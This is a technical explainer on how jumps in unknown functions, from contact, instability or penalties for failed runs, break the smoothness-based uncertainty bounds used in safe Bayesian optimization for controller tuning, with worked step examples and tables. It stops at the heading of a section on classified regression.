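# Discontinuities in unknown functions: uncertainty bounds for learning-based control

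## Unknown functions, uncertainty tubes and where jumps come from

Learning-based control uses machine learning to design or operate a control system, the part of a robot, vehicle or industrial plant that turns measurements into commands. Engineers use it when they have no complete model of the machine and must learn the missing part from data. A wrong prediction can damage real hardware, so many of these methods also compute an upper and a lower bound between which the unknown quantity should lie. They then keep the machine to settings that are harmless even at the unfavourable bound. Most such bounds assume smoothness, meaning that similar settings give similar results. Contact, friction, falls and emergency stops can violate this assumption, because the result may change abruptly between two nearly identical settings.

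### A tuning task and its unknown functions

In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) tune the controller of a Furuta pendulum, a laboratory device in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a rod swings freely from the arm's end. To keep the rod upright, the controller multiplies the angle and speed of both the arm and the rod by four numbers, called gains, and adds the results to get the motor command. Two of the gains can be tuned, and together they form the parameter a.

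One experiment consists of choosing a, letting the pendulum run for 1,000 time steps and recording the angles. The recording gives a reward h₀(a), which is higher the closer the rod and arm stay to their target positions, and two constraint values. The first is π/2 minus the largest arm angle, and the second is π/4 minus the largest rod angle. A constraint value of zero or more means that the angle stayed within its limit. Each observation is noisy, so the experimenter sees y = h(a) + ε. Nobody has a formula for these functions, so the only way to learn their value at some a is to run the machine with that a.

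Experiments take time, so the number needed matters. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cart balancing a pole, where each run takes 30 seconds. Tuning one gain takes three random runs and about ten chosen ones. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a large neural network by trial and error, typically needs millions of interactions.

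The dynamics of the machine may be unknown too, as well as the reward and the constraints. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) write the dynamics as xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), where the present state xₖ, the command uₖ and a disturbance wₖ determine the next state xₖ₊₁. The function f takes a state and a command at one moment, whereas a reward or constraint function in a tuning task takes a parameter that stays fixed for a whole experiment.

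Engineers use the bounds on these functions for different things. They use a bound on the error of learned dynamics to set how much margin a planner leaves. In model predictive control, for instance, the controller repeatedly plans a short sequence of commands on the model and carries out the first. The designer can tighten the constraints in the plan by the bound on the prediction error. Engineers use a lower bound on a constraint to decide which parameters they may try on the machine, and an upper bound on the reward to find the parameters that could still turn out to be the best. If the reward bound is wrong, the engineer wastes experiments or settles for a mediocre controller, while an error in either of the other two bounds can destroy the machine.

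Sui and colleagues proposed the first formulation of safe tuning in 2015 with an algorithm called SafeOpt, which defined safety as keeping the reward itself from falling below a minimum. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) separated the safety constraints from the reward. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) likewise gives each safety constraint of a vehicle controller its own model.

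### Smoothness, tubes and safe sets

The simplest way to state that a function changes gradually is the Lipschitz constant, a number L such that

|h(a) − h(a′)| ≤ L · |a − a′| for every pair of parameters a and a′.

With L = 5, shifting the parameter by 0.1 changes the value by at most 0.5. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that such a constant is meaningful in practice because it bounds the rate of change, which an engineer can relate to physics or to a simulation.

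The more common tool is the Gaussian process (GP), a probability model over whole functions. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 papers that tuned controllers or robots on hardware with Bayesian methods, and found only one that used a different kind of model. A GP needs a kernel, a function k(a, a′) that states how strongly the values at two parameters are related. A usual choice is the squared exponential kernel

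k(a, a′) = exp(−(a − a′)² / 2ℓ²),

where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the relation fades. At a distance of one length scale the kernel has the value 0.61, and at three length scales 0.01.

From the kernel and the measurements follow a predicted value μ(a), the mean, and a standard deviation σ(a) at every parameter:

μ(a) = k(a)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y and σ²(a) = k(a, a) − k(a)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(a).

Here y is the list of measurements, k(a) the list of kernel values between a and the parameters already tried, K the table of kernel values among those parameters, I the identity matrix and s² the variance of the noise. The prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements. The formula for σ does not contain y. As long as the kernel and the noise variance stay fixed, the standard deviation depends on where the experimenter has measured and not on the values measured, so a surprising result leaves it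 as large as an expected one would.

To every kernel belongs a space of functions, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and to this space a measure of size and roughness, the RKHS norm. For a function that is a finite sum of kernel bumps, h(a) = Σₙ αₙ k(a, aₙ), the norm is

‖h‖ = √( Σₙ Σₘ αₙ αₘ k(aₙ, aₘ) ).

A single bump of height 1 under the squared exponential kernel has norm 1. A function that changes a lot over a short distance needs large weights of opposite sign on neighbouring bumps, and has a large norm. Unlike a rate of change, the norm has no counterpart in engineering practice. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, judge that nobody can yet reliably derive an upper limit on it from the usual prior knowledge about a machine.

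An uncertainty tube is a lower bound ℓ(a) and an upper bound u(a) at every parameter that together enclose the unknown function with a stated probability:

P[ ℓ(a) ≤ h(a) ≤ u(a) for all a ] ≥ 1 − δ.

With a GP the tube normally takes the form μ(a) ± β σ(a), and the whole difficulty lies in choosing the factor β. The safe set then consists of the parameters whose lower bound clears the safety threshold on every constraint:

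S = { a : ℓᵢ(a) ≥ threshold of constraint i, for every i }.

Bayesian optimization (BO) tunes parameters by successive experiments. It fits a model, usually a GP, to all results so far, rates how informative or promising each candidate is, runs the highest-rated one and repeats. Safe Bayesian optimization (safe BO) chooses only from the safe set and needs at least one parameter setting that the engineer already knows to be safe. Stenger and colleagues distinguish it from constrained BO, where only the final setting has to satisfy the constraints and violations during tuning are acceptable. This distinction matters on hardware, where a violation can mean that a robot falls.

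### What the stated probability covers

Two tubes with the same "95 per cent" can promise very different things, and the question of jumps makes the difference important.

A pointwise bound holds with the stated probability at any one parameter, while a uniform bound holds with that probability at all parameters at once. Safe BO needs a uniform bound because the algorithm searches the entire range for parameters that look safe. Many implementations of SafeOpt set β = 2, which gives the band μ ± 2σ. At a single input, this band contains about 95 per cent of a Gaussian distribution. Fiedler and colleagues tested this choice on 100 random functions with 10,000 noisy data sets each. On average, the function left the band somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. They drew the measurements from the interval [0, 1] and checked the band on [−2, 2], so some of the failures may lie where the GP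 had no data. Other conditions favoured the bound, since the functions were smooth and the GP used the same kernel that had generated them.

Guarantees also differ in whether the unknown function is fixed or random. In the SafeOpt setting, the function is fixed and only the noise in the data is random, so the guarantee applies to every function that meets the assumptions, including the worst case. For a marginal guarantee, the function is assumed to be a random draw from some model, and the guarantee holds for a stated share of the draws. Tokmak and colleagues construct tubes that are uniform over the parameters and marginal with respect to the function. They acknowledge that this allows more freedom in modelling but gives up the worst-case guarantee.

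An average over functions can hide large differences between them, as it does in the results from Fiedler and colleagues. The average of 2,727 failures had a standard deviation of 3,882 across the 100 functions, so the band must have failed on most data sets for some functions and on very few for others. Suppose that one machine in twenty has a jump and the rest are smooth. A tube that covers every smooth function and misses every jump then has a marginal coverage of 95 per cent. That figure is correct for the population but useless to the owner of a machine with a jump.

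### Where jumps come from

Instability is the case that controller tuning meets most often. Take a linear system in which each time step multiplies a deviation by a factor ρ, and let ρ depend smoothly on a gain. After 1,000 steps with ρ = 0.99, a deviation of one degree has shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of a degree. With ρ = 1.01 it would have grown to more than 20,000 degrees. No machine gets that far. It hits a mechanical stop, or an operator or an automatic safety function ends the run, as Stenger and colleagues describe. What remains is a normal result on one side of the limit and an aborted experiment on the other. If the engineer enters a fixed penalty for aborted runs, as early studies did, the recorded function has a jump exactly at the border. (A setting in which a failed run returns no usable measurement is called a crash constraint.)

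Physical contact produces jumps without anybody intervening. In a rigid-body model, the force between a foot and the floor is zero while there is any gap and jumps to a finite value when they touch. *Learning Deployable Locomotion Control via Differentiable Simulation* (2024) locates this discontinuity at a penetration depth of zero and a second one, in the friction force, at a sliding velocity of zero. The second follows from Coulomb friction, in which a force of constant size opposes the sliding motion. When the motion reverses, the force changes sign and so jumps by twice its size. The body may also stick when its velocity reaches zero, which is why a slowly pulled object often moves in jerks.

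*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) reduces such effects to tasks with a single tunable quantity. In one task, a thrower tries to send a ball as far as possible over a wall. A slightly lower throw hits the wall, and the distance drops abruptly. In another, a ball strikes a pivoting bar and should transfer as much angular momentum to it as possible. Moving the point of impact in one direction increases the transfer until the ball misses the bar altogether. The best setting is therefore right beside the jump, and an optimizer that follows the improvement moves directly toward it. The tasks are meant as abstractions of contact-rich work such as robotic manipulation.

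Some jumps come from how the designer defines the reward. A reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise jumps wherever success turns into failure, even if the robot's motion varies smoothly with its parameters.

### True jumps and steep slopes

A strict jump arguably exists only in the model, since real materials give way a little and many simulators replace the jump with a steep continuous curve. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, illustrate this with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−x/T)), which climbs from 0 to 1 and is continuous for every positive T. Its steepest slope is 1/(4T), so at T = 0.001 its Lipschitz constant is 250. A true jump of height J has no finite Lipschitz constant, because two points on either side can be arbitrarily close while their values stay about J apart.

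A bound with L = 250 is therefore valid for the sigmoid, but no L is valid for the jump. Laboratory data may not distinguish the two. If the steep part occupies one per cent of the parameter range, twenty randomly placed experiments miss it with a probability of 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent, and the results then show two flat levels whether the function is a sigmoid or a jump. In simulation, softer contact models do not remove the difficulty. *Rethinking Optimization with Differentiable Simulation from a Global Perspective* (2022) finds that, in a task where a ball must bounce to reach a target, discontinuities over the ball's initial velocity persist in a simulator with a relaxed contact model. According to *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025), contact models that replace rigid contact with a stiff spring can be smooth, but their gradients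 become less accurate as the stiffness grows.

How much this matters depends on what the function is used for. Suh and colleagues study gradient estimates for policy learning and show that averages over a few samples can look reliable while missing the rare, very steep part of the function. Onoda and colleagues re-examined this error and found that it plays a minimal role in standard robotics tasks. Their result should not reassure anyone who needs a safety bound, because a learning algorithm that averages over many gradients can tolerate an occasional bad one, whereas a tube has to hold even at the parameter where the function drops.

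Random variation between runs also blurs jumps. If the effective parameter scatters around a with a standard deviation of 0.01, the expected value of a function with a jump of height 1 becomes a smooth curve whose steepest slope is about 40. Tuning methods often model this expected value, which may be quite well-behaved, but each individual run still ends on one side of the jump or the other.

### Jumps over states and jumps over parameters

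A bouncing ball's velocity reverses abruptly at the floor, so its dynamics are discontinuous in the state. But if an engineer tunes the height a from which the ball falls, and the reward is the height of the first rebound, the reward grows continuously with a. A discontinuity in the dynamics therefore need not appear in the reward function, and a bound on the reward function can remain valid where a bound on the dynamics fails.

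The reward can also jump when the dynamics are smooth. Suppose a vehicle with smooth dynamics follows a path that shifts a little to the left as a increases, until at some value of a it just touches an obstacle. If the experiment returns 1 for a clear run and 0 for a collision, the reward jumps at that value, although the vehicle's motion up to the point of contact does not. The engineer can sometimes avoid this by recording a different quantity. Tokmak and colleagues mention the minimum distance to an obstacle over a run as a typical constraint, and for this vehicle that distance shrinks continuously towards zero as the path approaches the obstacle. Such a substitute requires a sensor that measures the distance to failure, which may be hard to find for a walking robot that either keeps its footing or falls.

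### A constraint with one step

The smallest case that contains the problem has one parameter and one constraint. Let a lie in [0, 1], and let

h(a) = 1 for a below 0.6, and h(a) = −1 for a from 0.6 on.

An experiment is safe when h(a) is at least 0, so all parameters below 0.6 are safe and all others are unsafe. The jump height is J = 2. For example, a could be a gain with a stability limit at 0.6, where a completed run counts as 1 and an aborted run as −1.

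In the step example, a run at a = 0.59 returns the same value as a run at a = 0.1, apart from noise, so no number of safe measurements reveals where the edge lies or that there is one. Information about the edge can come only from a failed experiment or from what the user assumed about h beforehand. The pendulum's angle constraints behave differently as long as the swings grow gradually with the gains, because the measured margin then shrinks as the gains approach the limit, and the experimenter can tell that the limit is near.

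## How smoothness-based bounds work, and how a jump breaks them

The bounds published between about 2009 and 2019 assume that the unknown function h is smooth. Some assume h is a random draw from a GP, others that it is a fixed function with a known limit on its RKHS norm or Lipschitz constant. These bounds work well on smooth functions, where a few experiments can certify a wide range of parameters. If h drops abruptly, either the uncertainty tube misses the drop and the algorithm approves an unsafe parameter, or the user widens the tube until it contains the drop and the algorithm can no longer approve anything new.

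### How large the factor β has to be

Using the tube μ(a) ± βσ(a) requires a value for β. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues derived values for β in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009), for an algorithm that searches for the maximum of an unknown function without safety constraints. The later SafeOpt algorithm uses their approach.

The easiest case is a finite list of N parameters and a function h that is a random draw from the GP. After some measurements, h(a) follows a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a). It lies more than β standard deviations from the mean with probability at most exp(−β²/2). Adding these probabilities over all N parameters and all experiments t = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives a total below δ if

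β = √( 2 ln( N π² t² / 6δ ) ).

For 1,000 parameters and δ = 0.05, β is 4.6 at the first experiment and 5.7 at the twentieth, while many implementations use 2. Tokmak and colleagues call this bound highly conservative because it grows with the number of parameters. But it grows slowly, and for a million parameters β is 5.9 at the first experiment.

A continuous range contains infinitely many parameters, so the sum is unbounded. Srinivas and colleagues therefore add a condition on the slopes of the random function: the probability of a slope steeper than L must fall very quickly as L grows. The squared exponential kernel meets this condition. The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck kernel fails it because its random functions, though continuous, are extremely jagged. Srinivas and colleagues conjecture that no comparable result holds for this kernel. The proof therefore fails even for some rough functions that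 have no jumps.

Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, derive a bound that users can compute directly. They lay a grid of spacing τ over the range, bound the error at the grid points as above, and add an allowance for what can happen between them. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|h(a) − μ(a)| ≤ β σ(a) + (L + L_μ) τ + β ω(τ) for all a.

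L and L_μ are the Lipschitz constants of h and the mean, and ω(τ) bounds how much σ can change over a distance τ. The factor β is √(2 ln(M/δ)), where M is the number of grid points. On the interval [0, 1] with τ = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, β is about 4.5, and a grid a hundred times finer raises it to about 5.4. Users can therefore refine the grid until the allowance is negligible while increasing β only slightly, even if their value for L is far too high.

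When L is unknown, Lederer and colleagues derive a value from the kernel that holds with a chosen probability. For a squared exponential kernel with variance 1 and length scale 0.2 on [0, 1], their formula gives about 400 at a risk of 5%. This is very cautious, since the slope at any given point has a standard deviation of only 5. The theorem also establishes that functions drawn from the GP are continuous with probability one. A finite L therefore exists because the model rules out jumps, which is not evidence that the machine has none.

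The allowance between grid points fails at a jump because no finite L is valid across it. In the step example, L·τ would have to be at least 2 for every τ, so refining the grid would no longer help.

### Bounds for a fixed function

An engineer with one particular machine may prefer a guarantee for a fixed function. Srinivas and colleagues also proved one for functions whose RKHS norm is at most B:

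β² = 2B² + 300 γ ln³(t/δ).

The quantity γ, the maximum information gain, measures how much the most informative choice of measurements could reveal about a function drawn from the GP. With γ = 5, t = 20 and δ = 0.05, β exceeds 560, and a tube of that width is useless for certifying parameters. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, reduced the factor to

β = B + R √( 2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ),

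where R limits the size of the noise. For R = 0.1 and the same γ and δ, the noise term is now 0.42. Their theorem does require a nominal noise variance slightly above 1 in the GP formulas, and this keeps σ large until many measurements have accumulated. Fiedler and colleagues list later versions that replace γ with a determinant computed from the parameters actually tried.

The proof splits the error into a part caused by noise and a part that would remain if every measurement were perfect. Chowdhury and Gopalan bound the noise-free part by ‖h‖ σ(a), which is where the B in the formula comes from. Better sensors or repeated measurements reduce only the noise part. A jump enlarges the noise-free part because it makes ‖h‖ infinite.

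The bounds for random draws and for fixed functions cover different cases. Srinivas and colleagues point out that a draw from the GP has an infinite RKHS norm with probability one, because draws are rougher than the functions in the RKHS. So a user who believes the GP model cannot get the norm bound B from it. If the kernel meets the smoothness conditions of both kinds of bound, neither covers functions with jumps.

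### SafeOpt and the step to untried parameters

SafeOpt uses the tube to decide which experiment comes next. In the version for several constraints, which *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* presents, all thresholds are zero. After each experiment the algorithm updates the tube and then extends the safe set with the Lipschitz constant. It approves a new parameter a′ if, for every constraint i, the current safe set contains some a with

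ℓᵢ(a) − L · |a − a′| ≥ 0.

The lower bound at a has to be high enough to absorb the worst possible decline on the way to a′.

Within the safe set, the algorithm considers two groups of parameters. Potential maximizers are those whose upper bound on the reward is at least as high as the best lower bound. Potential expanders are those where a very good measurement would let the algorithm add a new parameter to the safe set. The algorithm runs the parameter with the widest tube from either group. For common kernels, this parameter usually lies on the border of the safe set, so SafeOpt explores outward first.

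Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm never tries an unsafe parameter. They also prove that after a finite number of experiments it comes within ε of the best reachable reward. A parameter is reachable if repeated Lipschitz steps from the initial safe set would lead to it, assuming the constraints on the current safe set are known to within ε. The comparison excludes safe parameters that cannot be reached this way.

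In practice they leave out L, because a wrong value makes the algorithm either too cautious or unsafe, and approve parameters using only the GP's lower bound. They tested this version on a quadrotor that had to move by one metre, and deliberately included gains in the search range that would cause a crash. In 30 experiments, the algorithm tried no gains whose performance fell below the safety threshold. But control performance can worsen well before a vehicle crashes, so the test does not show how the method works when performance drops abruptly.

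A wrong bound can cause safety violations even on smooth functions. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one smooth test function, and 2,862 runs included an unsafe experiment when β was 2. No runs did with a valid factor and the true norm, but 1,338 did with a norm of 2.5, well below the true one. They had set δ to 0.01, which allows about 100 unsafe runs. If the function has a jump and the kernel is continuous, any finite norm is too low.

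### The step example with a Lipschitz constant

Suppose the engineer measures h without noise and believes that L = 2. A run at a = 0.55 returns 1. SafeOpt then classifies every parameter within 1/2 of 0.55 as safe, which is the interval from 0.05 to 1. This interval includes the entire unsafe region, although the algorithm made no mistake.

A larger L delays the failure. With L = 250, each measurement of 1 certifies a distance of 0.004. Starting from a = 0.1 and always measuring at the right-hand border, the algorithm needs 125 experiments before it certifies a = 0.6. All of them return 1, so the algorithm continues, and the next experiment fails. The same happens with every finite L, because a safe measurement less than 1/L from the edge certifies parameters beyond it.

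The engineer could also restrict the search to a grid with spacing Δ and choose L large enough to cover the jump. The values at the last safe and the first unsafe grid point differ by 2, so this requires L = 2/Δ. The certified distance is 1/L = Δ/2, but the next grid point is Δ away, so the safe set never grows, whether at a = 0.1 or at a = 0.59. A finer grid does not help, because halving the spacing doubles L. SafeOpt's guarantee still holds, but the best reachable parameter is the best of those the engineer already knew to be safe.

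For a jump of height J, the constant L must be at least J/Δ. A measured value that lies m above the threshold then certifies safety up to a distance of at most mΔ/J. Expansion to the next grid point therefore requires m ≥ J, a measured margin at least as large as the jump. This makes sense at an edge, because the value would still be safe after a drop of J. But a single constant L imposes the same condition everywhere, including where h is flat.

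Exploration can still make progress when the constraint has larger margins. Let h(a) = 4 − 5a below 0.6 and −1 from 0.6 on, so that the value declines steadily from 4 to 1 and then drops by 2. On a grid with spacing 0.01, the largest difference between neighbours is 2.05. The safe set grows as long as the measurements are at least that high, so it reaches a = 0.4 and leaves out the last third of the safe range. An engineer who knows a limit on the jump height can predict where exploration will stop, but needs that limit before the first experiment. Fiedler and colleagues make the same objection to estimating L from data, because the estimate requires experiments that must already be safe.

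### The same failure in terms of the RKHS norm

Many users never specify L and rely on the kernel and a norm limit. The kernel also determines how quickly a function can change. For any function in the RKHS, Chowdhury and Gopalan give the inequality

|h(a) − h(a′)| ≤ ‖h‖ · d(a, a′), with d(a, a′)² = k(a, a) − 2k(a, a′) + k(a′, a′).

The kernel distance d replaces the ordinary distance, and the norm replaces L. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) uses this inequality directly to move from safe parameters to untried ones.

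If the kernel is continuous, d(a, a′) shrinks to zero as a′ approaches a. If a function has a finite norm, the difference between its values at a and a′ must then also shrink to zero, so an RKHS with a continuous kernel contains no function with a jump.

The kernel k(a, a′) = 1 + min(a, a′) on [0, 1] allows exact calculations. Its kernel distance is √|a − a′|, and the functions in its RKHS may have sharp corners, which makes it one of the more tolerant choices. Replace the jump in the step example with a ramp of width w, which falls in a straight line from 1 at c = 0.6 − w to −1 at 0.6. This function is a sum of three kernel terms:

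h(a) = k(a, 0) + (2/w) k(a, c) − (2/w) k(a, c + w).

The first term is always 1. The other two cancel below c, and above c their sum falls until it reaches −2 at the end of the ramp. Inserting the three weights into the formula for the RKHS norm gives

‖h‖² = 1 + (4/w²) · [k(c, c) − 2k(c, c + w) + k(c + w, c + w)] = 1 + (4/w²) · w = 1 + 4/w.

The norm grows without limit as the ramp gets steeper. After a noise-free measurement of 1, the certified distance is 1/‖h‖² using the norm and w/2 using the Lipschitz constant 2/w.

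| Width of the ramp | Lipschitz constant | RKHS norm | Distance certified by L | Distance certified by the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 6.4 | 0.05 | 0.024 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 20 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 63 | 0.0005 | 0.00025 |

In the table, a norm of 63 permits a shorter step than a Lipschitz constant of 2,000, even though an engineer might well consider 63 a generous limit and 2,000 an absurd one.

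The GP tube gives the same result as the inequality. To the right of the last measurement, this kernel's mean stays at the last measured value and σ equals the square root of the distance. The lower bound after a measurement of 1 is therefore 1 − B√|a − a′|. Suppose an engineer enters B = 6.4, the correct norm for a ramp of width 0.1, but the machine has a true jump. Values of a up to 0.024 beyond each safe measurement are then approved. After a safe run at a = 0.59, this includes a = 0.61, where the true value is −1.

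Smoother kernels are much more restrictive. According to Lederer and colleagues, the RKHS of the squared exponential kernel contains only analytic functions. An analytic function that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere. So no norm bound, however large, covers a constraint that is exactly flat on the safe side and lower on the other, even if the transition is gradual.

### Why a finite grid hides the problem

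Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig state their theory for a finite set of parameters, where the objection about infinite norms seems not to apply. If the kernel is positive definite, as the squared exponential kernel is, some function in the RKHS passes through any finite list of values. The smallest norm of such a function is √(hᵀK⁻¹h), where h is the list of values and K is the matrix of kernel values between the grid points. This norm is always finite, so the step example on a grid satisfies the assumptions of the safety theorem if B is large enough.

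With the kernel 1 + min(a, a′), the function of smallest norm through the grid values falls in a straight line from the last safe grid point to the first unsafe one, a distance Δ away. Its norm is √(1 + 4/Δ), which is about 20 for Δ = 0.01. One grid step beyond a safe measurement, σ is √0.01 = 0.1, so the tube is about 1 ± 20 × 0.1 and extends from −1 to 3. It correctly contains the unsafe value −1, so the algorithm cannot approve the point. With a grid a hundred times finer, the norm is ten times larger and σ ten times smaller, so the tube at the next grid point is practically unchanged.

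Measurements on both sides do not help much either. If the engineer knows two grid points are safe but has skipped the one between them, σ at the skipped point is √(Δ/2). The lower bound there is 1 − √2, or about −0.41, so the algorithm has to exclude that point.

The kernel-distance inequality must hold for the two grid points on either side of the jump, so ‖h‖ times the kernel distance between them is at least J. If the kernel distance depends only on how far apart two parameters are, the same allowance applies between all neighbouring grid points, so a step based on the inequality again needs a margin of at least J.

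For the squared exponential kernel, the finite norm can be very large. With a length scale of 0.2 and a grid spacing of 0.01, three neighbouring values of 1, 1 and −1 force a norm of at least 566. If an engineer picked a round number such as 10 as the bound, the function would violate it by a wide margin, and no safe measurement would reveal the violation.

### A continuous model misses by at least half the jump

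Srinivas and colleagues note that, for most of the kernels they discuss, functions in the RKHS can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The same is not true of a function with a jump, so even a lot of data may not make up for an unsuitable kernel.

Any continuous approximation g of the step example stays close to g(0.6) immediately on either side of the edge. The true value is 1 immediately to the left and −1 immediately to the right, so the errors there are close to |1 − g(0.6)| and |−1 − g(0.6)|. These two quantities add up to at least 2, so at least one is 1 or more. By the same argument, a continuous approximation has an error of at least J/2 arbitrarily close to a jump of height J.

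The mean of a GP with a continuous kernel is continuous, so the argument applies to it whatever the data. A valid tube therefore needs βσ to be at least about J/2 next to the jump. But σ depends on where the measurements are, not on their values. Suppose J = 2, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the measurements are so close to the jump that, under the kernel, they are effectively repeated measurements at one parameter. After four measurements, σ is about 0.05 and β has to be at least 20. After a hundred, σ is about 0.01 and β has to be at least 100. If β is fixed, more data near the jump make the tube narrower around a mean that is still wrong by half the jump.

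A valid tube with continuous bounds also excludes some safe parameters. Its lower bound is at most −1 at a = 0.6, so by continuity it is already below zero on a short stretch to the left. The engineer loses this stretch, but the loss is small and may even be welcome as a safety margin.

### How a jump distorts fitted length scales

So far the kernel was fixed, but many users of Bayesian optimization fit its length scale to the measurements. They usually do this by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. A jump then affects the tube far from the edge, and the direction of the error depends on which side of the edge the data come from.

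Suppose first that the data include a failed run. A long length scale implies that neighbouring values are nearly equal, so neighbouring measurements of 1 and −1 are very improbable under it. For a kernel value of 0.99 between the two parameters, variance 1 and no noise, the log-likelihood is 97 lower than if the two values were unrelated. For a pair with equal values, it is about 2.5 higher. If we count pairs separately, one pair across the jump therefore outweighs about forty pairs on the flat parts. As a result, the fit widens the tube, either by shortening the length scale or by raising the noise variance and treating the drop as measurement error.

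At a distance of 0.05 from a single safe measurement, with β = 2, reducing the length scale from 0.2 to 0.02 lowers the lower bound from 0.48 to −1.95. After one failed run, the algorithm may stop classifying parameters as safe even if they are unrelated to the edge.

In safe BO, the opposite case occurs first because the algorithm starts with only safe measurements. In the step example, these all equal 1, so maximum likelihood favours the longest length scale the user permits. If that length scale is 2, and β = 2 as before, a measurement at a = 0.55 gives a lower bound of about 0.90 at a = 0.65, where the true value is −1.

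Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig advise against such fitting because the resulting tube may fail to contain the function when the algorithm uses the fitted model to choose its next data. This problem does not depend on jumps. They fix the length scales before the experiments and treat them as prior knowledge, which prevents the distortion but requires the engineer to know in advance how quickly the function can change.

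### Why some assumption about jumps is unavoidable

Within the GP framework, the kernel that comes closest to assuming nothing about smoothness is 1 for identical parameters and 0 for all others. *Stochastic Process Bandits* (2016) describes it as an extreme case in which the random function is white noise and the information gain grows in proportion to the number of measurements. Each experiment is informative only about the parameter it tests. At every untried parameter the mean is 0 and σ is 1, whatever the data, so the algorithm never adds a new parameter to the safe set.

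If the unknown function may jump at any single parameter, no algorithm can both guarantee safety and reliably approve safe parameters outside the initial safe set. Let a* be any parameter outside that set, and compare two functions. The first equals 1 everywhere, and the second differs only at a*, where it equals −1 and is unsafe. Until the algorithm tries a*, both functions produce data with the same probabilities, so it approves a* equally often for both. Approving a* is an error for the second function, so a guarantee with failure probability δ allows it in at most a share δ of runs. The algorithm can therefore approve a* in at most a share δ of runs for the first function too, even though a* is safe there and no matter how much data it has collected elsewhere.

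The result is the same for a function that may seem less artificial than one with a single bad point. Suppose the engineer knows that h has exactly one edge, with everything safe on the left and unsafe on the right. The edge could lie just before the first parameter the algorithm approves beyond the initial safe set, and all measurements so far would be the same.

Every guarantee that allows the safe set to expand includes an assumption about jumps, even if it is stated as a property of a kernel. A Lipschitz constant, or a norm bound with a continuous kernel, rules out jumps. A known limit on the jump height allows expansion where the safety margin exceeds that limit. Tubes built from sampled functions can include jumps, but they rely on the assumption that the unknown function comes from the same random model as the samples.

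A probability distribution for the edge shows how much the result depends on such an assumption. Suppose the engineer knows that a = 0.1 is safe and considers all edge positions between 0.1 and 1 equally likely. If the engineer accepts a total risk of five per cent, the safe set can grow from 0.1 to 0.145. If the engineer can also rule out an edge below 0.5, for example with a stability calculation, the same risk allows experiments up to 0.525.

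## Failed experiments and crash constraints, 2019 to 2024

Under a crash constraint, the penalty that the engineer enters for failed runs causes the jump in the recorded data. From 2019 on, several groups developed methods that either record only that a run failed or adjust the penalty to the data.

Some methods for such tasks try to find a good controller with few failures, assuming that a failure wastes time but does no lasting harm. Others, such as SafeOpt, try to certify every experiment as safe before it runs. Nearly all crash-constraint methods are of the first kind. They usually minimize a cost instead of maximizing a reward, and a constraint holds when its value is at or below a threshold c, so higher values are worse in what follows.

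### What a fixed penalty does to the model

*Classified Regression for Bayesian Optimization* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2019) collects examples of the older practice of assigning penalties to failures. Researchers assigned a large constant to a humanoid robot's failed attempts to balance a pole, a high cost to a two-legged robot that fell, and an infinite cost to a controller that destabilized its system. The data recorded before a failure often can't replace these assigned values, because an aborted run is shorter than a complete one and its cost may be orders of magnitude larger.

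The penalty assigned to a failed experiment can be too small. In an earlier study with the humanoid robot Apollo, a stable but poor controller had a higher cost than the penalty for failure. The team stopped, raised the penalty and started again, discarding the old data because the old penalty had influenced which experiments the algorithm chose.

A penalty can also be too large. The step example illustrates this when its edge is at 0.6 and every successful run has a cost of 1. The runs at a = 0.3 and a = 0.5 succeeded, and the run at a = 0.7 failed. The GP has a squared exponential kernel with length scale 0.2 and variance 1, a prior mean of 1 and no noise. In its prediction, the failed run has a weight of −0.15 at a = 0.4 and 0.22 at a = 0.55. Assigning the failed run a penalty P > 1 therefore lowers the predicted cost by 0.15 (P − 1) at a = 0.4 and raises it by 0.22 (P − 1) at a = 0.55.

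| Penalty for the failed run | Predicted cost at a = 0.4 (true cost 1) | Predicted cost at a = 0.55 (true cost 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 1.22 |
| 10 | −0.36 | 2.96 |
| 100 | −14.0 | 22.6 |

Near the border the model overestimates the cost, so the search avoids settings that may be among the best. At a = 0.4 the model underestimates the cost, because a smooth curve that climbs steeply to the penalty first dips below the successful measurements. With a penalty of 10, the model predicts a negative cost between two runs that both returned 1, and an algorithm looking for low costs will probably waste its next experiment there. The standard deviation at a = 0.4 is 0.13 whatever the penalty, so with a penalty of 10 the true cost is ten standard deviations from the prediction.

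### Classified regression: a failure as an inequality

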